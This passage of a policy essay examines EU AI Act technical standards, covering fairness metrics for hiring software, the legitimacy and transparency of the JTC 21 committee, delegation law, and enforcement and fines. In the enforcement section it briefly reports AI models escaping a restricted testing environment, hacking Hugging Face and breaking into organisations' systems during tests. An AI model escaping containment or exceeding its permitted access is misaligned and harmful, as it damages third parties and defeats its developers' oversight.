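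Each tool passes its own company's test and would fail the other's. Both companies have justified their choice, tested the tool and kept records, so both comply with the process. But an applicant's chances depend on which tool the employer buys. Company A's tool rejects many strong female applicants, while company B's sometimes recommends weak male applicants but hardly ever weak female ones.

A standard could limit this freedom by prescribing one measure for all recruitment software, but JTC 21 would first have to agree on it. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of the European standards bodies, notes that bias is highly contested even among technical experts. Leaving the choice to providers makes agreement easier, but it conflicts with the Commission's wish for standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices. Robustness is easier to standardise, because two laboratories can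 measure how far a system's accuracy falls without first agreeing on what is fair to applicants.

### Can a standard certify respect for a right?

Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell doubt that better drafting would solve the problem. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, they argue that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights.

Gornet and Maxwell start from the presumption of conformity, which requires a harmonised standard to separate products that comply from products that don't. They expect such standards always to aim to set thresholds. This premise has weakened since 2024, because the Commission has cited EN 18286, which covers procedures and records. A standard can therefore have legal effect without setting a threshold for the product. But a process standard on bias would leave companies A and B free to set their own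 thresholds.

Their next premise is that choosing a fairness measure is a value judgement, even when it looks technical. COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, was unfair to African-Americans by one measure and fair by another, and many fairness measures cannot be satisfied at the same time. The same difficulty arises in face recognition. One system might have an error rate of 3% in each of four groups, while another has 1% in three groups and 9% in the fourth. Both average 3%, so a standard based on averages would hide the fourth group's poor result. Comparing the best and worst groups would reveal it, but that measure is unstable. If the error rate in one of the groups at 1% fell to 0.5%, the ratio between worst and best would double from 9 to 18, although nobody was worse off.

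Ordinary safety standards also contain value judgements. A fire-resistance test implies a view about how much safety is worth paying for, and engineers have set such limits for decades. But people largely agree that fewer fires are better, whereas they disagree about what a fairness standard should reduce. Company A could improve its result by selecting more unqualified women, which company B would not regard as progress.

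Gornet and Maxwell also object to having a threshold. They argue that a maximum level of unfairness amounts to a permitted level of discrimination, which the law does not accept, and that companies could claim their products are "fair enough" and stop improving them. The example of the 15 additional women supports their worry. The American guideline suggests a partial answer, which is to treat the threshold as a warning sign. A score below 0.8 would have to be explained, but a score above it would give no protection. A harmonised standard could not easily work this way, because its purpose is to protect those who comply with it.

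The last premise is that whether a right has been violated depends on context and must be decided by a judge. The engineering-degree requirement may be justified at a bridge-building company and unjustified at a bank, and the provider sells the same tool to both, so no test before the sale can settle whether the requirement is justified. Gornet and Maxwell therefore conclude that standards should define measures, methods and a shared vocabulary, but should not choose the measure for a particular use, set the limit, or decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

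The best reply to this premise is that a presumption under the AI Act covers less than Gornet and Maxwell fear. Following a standard on bias would create a presumption that the provider had met its Article 10 duties, such as examining the data and taking appropriate measures, but not that an employer using the tool complies with equality law. A rejected applicant could still go to court. Gornet and Maxwell anticipate part of this reply, pointing out that consumers often mistake the CE marking for a guarantee of quality and that breast implants and glucose monitors have carried it despite serious defects. An employer could make the same mistake and stop checking its own results.

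Their argument therefore works well against any claim that a certified tool does not discriminate, but less well against a standard that only certifies a provider's efforts to find and reduce bias. It also leaves open who sets the thresholds for the tests that Article 9 requires, which must be chosen before the tool is sold. Gornet and Maxwell want regulators and judges to decide what is acceptable, but makers of recruitment software assess their own products, and a case may not reach a judge for years. Until then, the provider's own thresholds apply if the standard sets none.

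### Disclosure by default

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) suggest that standards require "ethical disclosure by default", meaning minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting. This would limit the provider's freedom without having standards bodies decide what fairness means. People closer to each use, with more right to make the ethical choices, could then make them with proper information. Laux and colleagues reject two other approaches. If standards bodies answered the ethical questions themselves, they would lack democratic legitimacy. If they only wrote down what their members already agreed on, they would leave the hard questions to developers and users.

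Every provider of recruitment software would have to publish a table like the one above, whichever measure it preferred. Company A would have to report the gap between qualified men and women alongside its ratio of 0.825. An employer could compare both products, and staff representatives could object to the purchase. The Act already requires instructions for deployers to include, where appropriate, how well a system performs for particular groups. Disclosure by default would go further by making the reports public and standardising what they contain. New York City already requires employers to publish selection ratios for some hiring tools, but it doesn't set a minimum ratio.

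The proposal fits equality law well because it produces evidence and leaves the courts to decide whether there was discrimination. Conditional demographic disparity could be one of the required figures. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that normative assumptions often remain implicit both in fairness metrics and in the reasoning of the Court of Justice. This is a reason to require providers to report their reasoning as well as their results. If company B had to explain why it ignored the weak men whom its tool selected, a judge could examine that explanation.

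Disclosure also has weaknesses. The figures depend on the test applicants, so a provider could choose a group for which its tool works well. A standard would have to specify how to select the applicants and how many to use, since results from 20 men and 20 women mean very little. Small employers may not understand the reports. The employer also usually chooses the tool, and its interests differ from those of the applicants, so an employer that cares mainly about speed may read the whole table and still buy the cheaper tool.

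Publishing a bias also does not remove it, and Article 10 requires appropriate measures to mitigate bias. A standard that required only disclosure could therefore hardly justify a presumption of conformity with that article. It would need to include at least a duty to correct the tool or explain why correction is not feasible. The four-fifths ratio could trigger that duty, provided that it applied to qualified applicants as well as to all applicants. The duty would then apply to Company B because its overall ratio is 0.775, and to Company A because its ratio among qualified applicants is 0.78 (35% divided by 45%), which its own test did not measure.

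## Legitimacy: who may decide what the principles mean

Some hiring tools would be allowed on the market if the lower of men's and women's selection rates had to be at least four-fifths of the higher, but not if it had to be at least nine-tenths. Parliament and the governments in the Council can claim the right to choose between these thresholds because they are elected. Nobody elects the experts in JTC 21, yet a standard they write can determine which products authorities presume to be lawful.

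### Three tests

Political scientists often judge the legitimacy of a decision by who had a say in it (input), whether the procedure was open and reviewable (throughput), and whether the result serves the public (output). A safety test written in secret by expert engineers could have more output legitimacy than one an elected parliament voted for in public, but less input and throughput legitimacy.

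When people agree on what a good result is, a standard that achieves it can be legitimate even if few people helped write it. Almost everyone wants fewer children to choke, so few parents mind that they had no part in choosing the width of the cylinder used to test toys for small parts. But people disagree about which of two hiring tools is fairer, so good results cannot justify a limit on bias in hiring software in the same way. A standard on bias therefore needs better participation and a more open procedure than a standard on toys.

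### Who takes part

Every adult EU citizen can vote for the European Parliament, and most governments in the Council answer to elected national parliaments. Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and anyone can look up how each member voted. Standards bodies have no comparable elections or public voting records.

But companies also lobby legislators. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, calls the Act "severely watered down" and describes self-assessment for most high-risk systems as an important win for industry. However, Parliament added an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, which some deployers must carry out, after critics complained that the Commission's proposal lacked one. Lobbyists also have to persuade legislators who can be voted out,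 whereas in JTC 21 companies' own employees help write the text.

Experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body, which usually charges a membership fee. A company with offices in five countries can join five national bodies, while a small company normally joins one. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had all voiced similar opinions in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager.

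EU law tries to compensate for this. Regulation 1025/2012, the general law on European standardisation, gives certain organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment a right to take part. They have no vote, but the EU helps to fund them. Based on figures in the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the four organisations together receive an average of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work. Some hold influential posts. Small Business Standards (SBS) leads the working group that wrote EN 18286 and that is drafting the standard on risk management, and ETUC has led a task group on inclusiveness since 2023.

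### Two counts of the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, so outsiders have to estimate whom the experts represent, and two counts reach opposite conclusions.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched 14 March 2025 |
| Method | LinkedIn profiles and posts, plus other online material | Experts' own answers |
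| People covered | 143 | The Commission gives no number |
| Consultants | Counted together with companies | The Commission does not say; it lists "independents" as a separate group |
| Result | Companies and consultancies: 55% | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents: more than half |
| Access to the data | Totals and method published | On the standards bodies' internal platform |

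Corporate Europe Observatory found that 78 of the 143 people came from companies (54) or consultancies (24). Universities and think tanks accounted for 23 and civil society for 13. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones, including Microsoft and IBM, with four current employees each.

The group admits that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. It sees no reason to suspect a bias, but there is an obvious reason to suspect one, since consultants use LinkedIn to find clients and civil servants usually don't. In January 2025 the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the group missed 57. Companies and consultancies would then account for 39% of the experts if none of the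 57 belonged to them, and 67.5% if all of them did.

The questionnaire has different weaknesses. Without the number of replies, outsiders cannot tell whether the people who answered resemble those who did not. The result also depends on who chose the label "independents". If self-employed consultants did, the questionnaire counted some people as outside industry whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted as part of it. Reclassifying all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample in this way would reduce industry's share from 55% to 38%. The two counts could therefore describe much the same committee.

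In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", although it had no official figures. In February 2026 it cited the questionnaire to show the opposite. The membership may have changed in between, but a different way of counting is at least as likely to explain the discrepancy.

Some national committees publish their membership lists, which give firmer evidence. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry holds more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Only 4% of the French members and two of the 89 British members come from civil society. These committees decide how their national delegations vote in JTC 21. But three countries are a small sample, and they may differ from countries whose committees don't publish their members.

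Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. An officer in one national committee told the campaign group that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the text. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) also reports an imbalance of participation and influence. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so this criticism comes from within the industry as well as from its opponents. The paper's complaint is mainly on behalf of start-ups, which cannot spare an engineer for years of meetings.

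The effort to finish the standards sooner has made broad participation harder. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the small groups finishing the six most delayed drafts consist of experts who were already active, and that some working group members objected. The committee's chair wrote a plan to take their concerns into account. A month later, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) described a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments. Outsiders can still comment during the public enquiry, but the draft is nearly finished by then, so they have less influence than the experts who wrote the first version.

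### Closed meetings and public law

Legislators also negotiate in private. Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final wording of most EU laws in closed meetings called trilogues. The compute threshold for general-purpose models entered the Act during such talks in late 2023. But members of Parliament have to disclose their meetings with lobbyists, the EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that the public can in principle see the working tables that negotiators use, and Parliament votes on the final text in public.

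JTC 21 is more secretive. Its agendas and minutes are confidential, and when participants use information from a meeting, its code of conduct forbids them to identify other attendees or their employers without those people's consent. This secrecy hardly matters to the public for an ordinary industrial standard, but it matters more for harmonised standards, for reasons given in two judgments of the Court of Justice.

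The first, *James Elliott* (2016), concerned crushed stone that James Elliott Construction bought from Irish Asphalt and used beneath a youth centre it built in Dublin. Pyrite in the stone made it swell, which damaged floors and ceilings, and the repairs cost more than €1.5 million. The builder sued, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal. A private body had written the text, but the Commission had requested and monitored the work, and the standard had legal effects only because of that publication.

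The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not decide whether the stone was good enough under the sales contract. An employer who buys faulty recruitment software could presumably argue the same against a provider that followed every relevant standard.

In *James Elliott*, the Court did not say whether it could annul a harmonised standard because of its content, as it can annul an act of the Commission. Someone who objects to a standard may have to challenge the Commission's decision to cite it. The Court also did not examine whether the EU was allowed to let a private body write harmonised standards.

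In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, on toys and on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell such documents. The General Court agreed with the Commission in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned the ruling. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people may need a harmonised standard to check whether a product complies with the law.

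For AI, this means that a rejected job applicant should be able to obtain a cited standard such as EN 18286 from the European Commission. The judgment does not clearly help anyone who wants to see the draft on bias. The Commission says that drafts, minutes and agendas have no legal effects and are therefore not part of EU law, so the reasons for disclosure do not apply to them. This is a fair reading of the judgment, but it means that the public's right to read a standard is strongest when it is too late to change the text.

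*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes two more gaps in the Court's ruling. The Court did not question the standards bodies' copyright, and it did not make clear whether the Commission must publish all cited standards or only release them on request. ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the General Court in late 2024 over the release of harmonised standards that contain their texts. The dispute matters for AI because JTC 21 is adopting some international documents, and ISO and IEC depend partly on income from selling them.

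An earlier case, about cigarettes, suggests another limit. EU law requires laboratories to measure tar and nicotine by ISO methods, which the public could read only for a fee. In 2022 the Court of Justice upheld this requirement, although the tobacco industry had taken part in ISO's work. But it also held that, unless the EU publishes such standards, they can bind companies that have access to the official text but not the general public.

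### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to open up the process through a complaint. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the employers of JTC 21's experts and for the minutes of the working group that handles risk management. On 16 July, before it had an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who cannot overrule the Commission. The group wanted the Commission to:

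- publish the experts' affiliations
- make consultants declare which clients they represent
- publish minutes and working documents
- improve the balance of interests in the committee.

It took these demands from the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. On 28 August the Commission answered the request for documents, saying it held neither the minutes nor the affiliations.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions and a request to inspect documents. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. In January, the Commission had told the campaign group that it was "not responsible" for the content of the standards or how the standards bodies produced them. Anjinho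 found this hard to reconcile with the case law.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission now accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, but still maintained that the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. It also rejected applying the rules for expert groups to JTC 21. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI systems, along with its expertise.

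That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against disclosing them. An engineer from Google could stay on the committee and publicly name Google as an employer. The Commission's only objection to disclosure was that somebody would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. It also said that the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not where the expert works. The officials who are supposed to check the committee's balance therefore cannot do so themselves.

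Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had ruled only on finished standards. It had taken no position on whether the public interest might also require disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more transparency from the standards bodies.

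In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), decided on 25 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

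The Ombudsman's decision clears the Commission of bad administration, which is a narrower question than legitimacy. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, so the Ombudsman cannot investigate them directly. She also did not rule on whether the EU may leave such choices to them. Her suggestions are not binding and came too late for EN 18286, but they could still affect the standards on bias, accuracy and human oversight if the Commission acts soon.

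### Judging the results

A defender of standards could accept most of these criticisms and still argue that engineers write better technical rules than politicians do. The Act provides some evidence for this, since its compute threshold is a crude measure of danger and legislators had to postpone requirements that were too vague to apply without standards.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best evidence so far on whether industry controls the results in JTC 21. An expert who took part in both the international and the European work told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for the international standard, which focuses on risks to the organisation. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the European editor for the subject. The push failed, and the committee instead produced EN 18286 after going through the international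 text line by line and departing from it where necessary.

Companies can therefore lose even where they are numerous, particularly when the Commission makes clear that it will not cite their preferred text. But the same dispute delayed the work on quality management by more than a year, and companies that prefer international standards may not mind delay. They also had a head start elsewhere, because more than a third of the documents JTC 21 was developing in autumn 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC standards. Corporate representatives edited six of the seven for which Corporate Europe Observatory could find an editor.

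It is too early to say whether the standards will make AI systems better, since the requirements they support do not apply yet.

### Did the EU delegate too much?

The most serious legal objection is that the EU had no right to leave these decisions to standards bodies at all. Two legal scholars, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, prepared the ground for it in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They expected the real rule-making to happen in standardisation, and doubted that the standards bodies had the expertise to deal with fundamental rights. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* adds that private organisations run almost the whole chain, from writing the standards to checking products against them. Combined with the EU's case law on delegation, the argument runs as follows:

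1. Words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" leave open choices about values, such as how much discrimination a hiring tool may risk.
2. Private bodies make these choices when they write harmonised standards.
3. Companies cannot realistically ignore the standards.
4. EU institutions may not give wide discretion to outside bodies.
5. Harmonised standards that make such choices therefore go beyond what the EU may delegate.

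The ban on delegating wide discretion comes from *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that collected levies from steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment and won. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it could supervise, but not a discretion so wide that the private bodies would in effect be making economic policy.

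The Court has since become more flexible. In 2014 it allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling (a way of betting that a price will fall) in emergencies, because legislators had set precise conditions and courts could review each decision. That regulator is a public body created by EU law, so the judgment is of limited help to CEN and CENELEC.

Whether a standard involves value choices depends on what it prescribes. EN 18286 mostly requires companies to assign responsibilities and keep records, which leaves little room for moral disagreement. A standard that set the minimum ratio between the selection rates of women and men would clearly involve a value choice. JTC 21 can avoid that choice by prescribing only how to measure bias, but then each provider chooses its own limit. Providers are also private bodies, and their deliberations are even less open than those of JTC 21.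 Strictly applying the objection to JTC 21 making value choices could therefore move the decision to a less legitimate place.

In *Public.Resource.Org*, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Laila Medina, argued that the Commission should count as the institution that adopts harmonised standards, while the private standards bodies only prepare them. If she is right, the Commission keeps the final decision. The Commission monitors the drafting, applies its checklist and can refuse to cite the result.

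But the Commission has less control when it can only reject a standard than it would have if it wrote the standard itself. Suppose JTC 21 were choosing between a minimum ratio of 0.8 and one of 0.9. Both might be compatible with the "appropriate measures" that Article 10 requires. The Commission would then have no legal ground to reject either, and the committee's preference would prevail. Gornet and Maxwell also cite doubts about whether the Commission has the staff and technical knowledge to examine standards fully. They add that Parliament and the member states can object to a standard but cannot veto it.

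Companies can legally ignore harmonised standards, and this is the usual reply to objections about the standards' legitimacy. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* calls the incentives to follow them "impractical to ignore" for most firms. This is most true for makers of biometric systems, but even they may refuse, whereas every steelmaker had to pay the levies in *Meroni*. That freedom does not help job applicants, who are affected by the value choices in a standard but have no say in whether the provider follows it.

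Defenders of the system can argue that the ban on delegation does not apply because the Commission gives away no power of its own. Standards bodies wrote standards long before the EU existed, and the law merely attaches a legal effect to some of them. In *James Elliott*, the Court also stressed that the law's essential requirements strictly governed the content of the standard. That argument is convincing for toys, since a standard on small parts has to prevent choking and can do little else. But the AI Act's requirement of an "appropriate" level of accuracy hardly limits what a standard can say. The case against delegation is therefore stronger for the AI Act than for most earlier product laws.

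The Court of Justice did not apply *Meroni* to harmonised standards in either *James Elliott* or *Public.Resource.Org*, so whether it applies to them remains open. A challenge to EN 18286 would probably fail because the standard contains few value choices. A challenge to a future standard that set a numerical limit on bias would be much stronger.

Common specifications would solve part of the problem, because a public institution would write them and member states would vote on them. But the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislators. In 2012 the Court annulled rules on guarding the EU's sea borders that the Council had adopted as implementing measures. The rules required political choices and could interfere with fundamental rights, so Parliament should have taken part. A Commission measure that set how much worse a hiring tool may treat women than men could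 meet the same objection. The delegation argument is therefore partly a criticism of Parliament and the Council, which left the terms vague.

### The proposed reform

The Commission proposed a standardisation regulation on 6 October 2026, mainly to speed up standard-setting. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The regulation would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, and let other standards organisations contribute. Adach also lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements, a chief standardisation officer, and measures to make standards more accessible.

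The changes could increase or reduce legitimacy. More use of common specifications would give elected governments a greater role. Admitting other organisations could bring in open-source developers, whom CEN and CENELEC have not always served well, but also industry consortia in which large companies have even more weight. The transparency requirements would help most if they covered experts' employers and the minutes of working groups, which were the main subjects of the Ombudsman's inquiry.

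Small businesses are not convinced that they will gain the stronger voice the Commission promises. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a press release sponsored by the employers' association SMEunited, warned that the proposal could limit their role to standards that support EU legislation. SMEunited then joined two other organisations in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which welcomes the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation. These groups would benefit from more seats and funding, but the evidence from JTC 21 supports their complaint that small companies struggle to take part.

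The Commission wants companies to be able to use interim outputs of the standards process to support conformity, which could reopen the dispute over access. Its main reason for keeping drafts and minutes from the public is that unfinished standards have no legal effects. If an unfinished standard can help a company show that its hiring tool is lawful, applicants the tool rejects will have a much better claim to read that standard.

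## Enforceability: who can be held to what

An employer that uses webcams to judge its employees' moods almost certainly breaks the AI Act. But an inspector who suspects that recruitment software is too inaccurate must first decide how accurate it should have been. Both the employer and the software's provider face little risk of enforcement in a country without inspectors.

A duty is enforceable to the extent that someone can identify breaches, someone looks for them, breaches have consequences, and injured people can take action themselves. Precise wording mainly helps with identifying breaches.

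| | Prescriptive rule | Open-ended requirement | Technical standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a breach be identified? | Usually, if it is clear whom the rule covers | Only after deciding what was "appropriate" | Yes, if it sets a test and a pass mark |
| Who looks for it? | Authorities, and sometimes the public | Authorities with technical experts | The provider or a notified body, then authorities |
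| What follows? | An order or a fine | The same, but with more room for dispute | Loss of the presumption of conformity |
| Can an injured person act? | By proving a simple fact | Usually only with expert evidence | By citing the standard as evidence |

Since harmonised standards are voluntary, no authority can fine a company merely for departing from one.

### Which authorities exist

The European Commission explains that national market surveillance authorities can order corrections, impose fines, monitor AI systems remotely, and examine documentation, data sets and source code. EU law on product checks also lets them inspect companies unannounced.

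Member states had to name these authorities, and the authorities that designate notified bodies, by 2 August 2025. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that nine countries had named both kinds. Twelve had named only one, or had got no further than draft laws and announcements. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither.

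Other sources disagree with parts of this count. The law firm CMS writes in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that all member states complied with their duty to notify the Commission. The institute's table is more convincing because it gives the legal position in each country. But it lists Denmark as settled, while the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in August that Denmark had not yet named a supervisor (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, 2026). Since June, Germany's upper house has cleared the implementing law, according to *KI-MIG*, a press release from TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies. The association now wants the government to build up capable authorities quickly.

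The Act requires states to name an authority and give it enough money, equipment and permanent expert staff (European Commission's *Article 70*). An authority with very few staff can compare the dates on an incident report, but it needs specialists to judge whether exam-scoring software is robust. Understaffing therefore hinders the enforcement of open-ended requirements more than that of precise ones.

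The lack of a market surveillance authority also weakens the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, which all 27 countries have named. Under the 2026 amendments, an equality body must go through the market surveillance authority to get a provider's AI Act documents. Where no such authority exists, the equality body has only the powers that other laws give it.

### The AI Office's powers

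The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and have a model taken off the market. The Office can also fine the provider.

The AI Office has a small technical staff, and the companies it supervises include several of the richest in the world. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38.

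The Office has more detailed powers over the AI systems it supervises. The 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, allow its officials to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

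### What a breach costs

The Act sets maximum fines as a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two applies to large companies, and usually the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The 2026 amendments extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat above the size limit for medium-sized ones, except for breaches of the bans. The last three columns show the maximum fine at different turnovers.

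| Breach | Maximum | Small company, €10 million | Small mid-cap, €100 million | Large company, €2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €700,000 | €35 million | €140 million |
| High-risk and disclosure duties | €15 million or 3% | €300,000 | €3 million | €60 million |
| Misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €100,000 | €1 million | €20 million |
| General-purpose model duties | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €15 million | €60 million |

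The maximum fine in the last row is not reduced for small companies, although the Commission must keep every fine proportionate. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a welfare office that misuses AI may face no fine.

The maximum fine matters less than the chance of being caught. Suppose proper testing of a recruitment tool costs €200,000 (an invented figure). A small company with a turnover of €10 million risks a fine of at most €300,000 by skipping the tests, so it saves money on average unless the chance of a fine is above two-thirds. For the large company in the table, a chance of 1 in 300 is enough to make testing cheaper. An order to withdraw the product may hurt a small company far more than the fine, but that also depends on an inspection.

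### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have imposed a fine under the Act. The original bans took effect in February 2025, but authorities began enforcing them only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Enforcement of the disclosure duties began on the same date. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so nobody can breach them.

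The AI Office has been more active. On 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

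These requests followed several serious incidents. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was soon in talks with both companies. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

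By October the Commission was investigating, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so the answer may depend on whether these models were already on sale. That boundary is fairly precise, but it excludes conduct that can do serious harm.

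In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of Parliament ask the Commission to go beyond questions and, where necessary, evaluate models, remove them from the market and impose fines.

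Four months is a short time to investigate a large company and give it a fair hearing, but procedure is not the only reason for the delay. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays reports that staffing and budget constraints have hampered enforcement.

### Can authorities fairly punish vague duties?

Under a basic principle of European law, people must be able to know in advance what the law may punish. A provider cannot tell exactly what to do from a requirement of "appropriate" accuracy, so a €15 million fine for getting it wrong may seem unfair.

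European courts accept the principle but allow a good deal of vagueness. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products that French law reserved for pharmacists, such as vitamin C, argued that the legal definition of a medicine was too unclear. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, partly because professionals can be expected to take care and get legal advice. A company that sells AI for hospitals can also take care and get legal advice.

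The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, shows how this works when fines are large. It requires companies to treat personal data fairly and protect it with "appropriate" security measures. Authorities can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for breaching its principles. They have imposed fines under terms like "fairly" and "appropriate" in cases of varying difficulty.

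Britain's data protection authority fined British Airways £20 million in 2020, when the GDPR still applied there, after hackers stole the data of more than 400,000 people. The authority listed ordinary precautions that the airline had not taken, some of which were already available in the operating system it used. It did not have to define exactly what level of security was appropriate.

In 2019, Germany's federal data protection authority fined the telecoms company 1&1 €9.55 million because its call centre gave out customer information to anyone who knew the customer's name and date of birth. A woman had obtained her former partner's new phone number this way. A court in Bonn agreed that the check was inadequate but cut the fine to €900,000. It considered the company's fault minor, since nobody had objected to the practice for years and no binding rules set out how call centres should identify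 callers.

Even "fairness" has led to a fine. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million for several breaches in its treatment of children's data, including unfairly nudging young users towards public settings. The European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national authorities, had serious doubts about TikTok's age checks, but did not find a breach because it lacked enough information to decide whether they were adequate.

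In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that authorities may impose GDPR fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. A company that should have known its conduct was illegal cannot escape a fine by saying it did not know. The AI Act has a similar condition for fines on model providers, but for other fines it lists intention and negligence among the factors to consider.

The GDPR is therefore good evidence that authorities can sometimes fairly punish breaches of vague duties, but weaker evidence that they can do so in borderline cases. Companies also knew much more about ordinary data security in 2018 than they know today about the robustness of AI systems. The first fines under Article 15 of the AI Act are more likely to go to providers that hardly tested their systems than to those that chose a debatable pass mark.

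An authority can deal with borderline cases by specifying the duty before it punishes anyone. Suppose a model developer sells a recruitment tool built on its own model, and the AI Office suspects that the tool is biased. Under the 2026 amendments, the developer can offer to test it every three months on 5,000 applications and correct any gap above a stated limit. The Office can make this commitment binding and fine the developer for breaking it. The open-ended requirement then works like a prescriptive rule for that company, but its competitors still have to guess what the requirement demands of them.

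### Do precise criteria lead to box-ticking?

The opposite complaint is that precise criteria make companies concentrate on the paperwork. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, is a test case. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use these tools to commission a yearly audit comparing selection rates by sex and ethnic group, publish the selection ratios, and notify applicants. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

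For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 13 notices and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had visibly published an audit.

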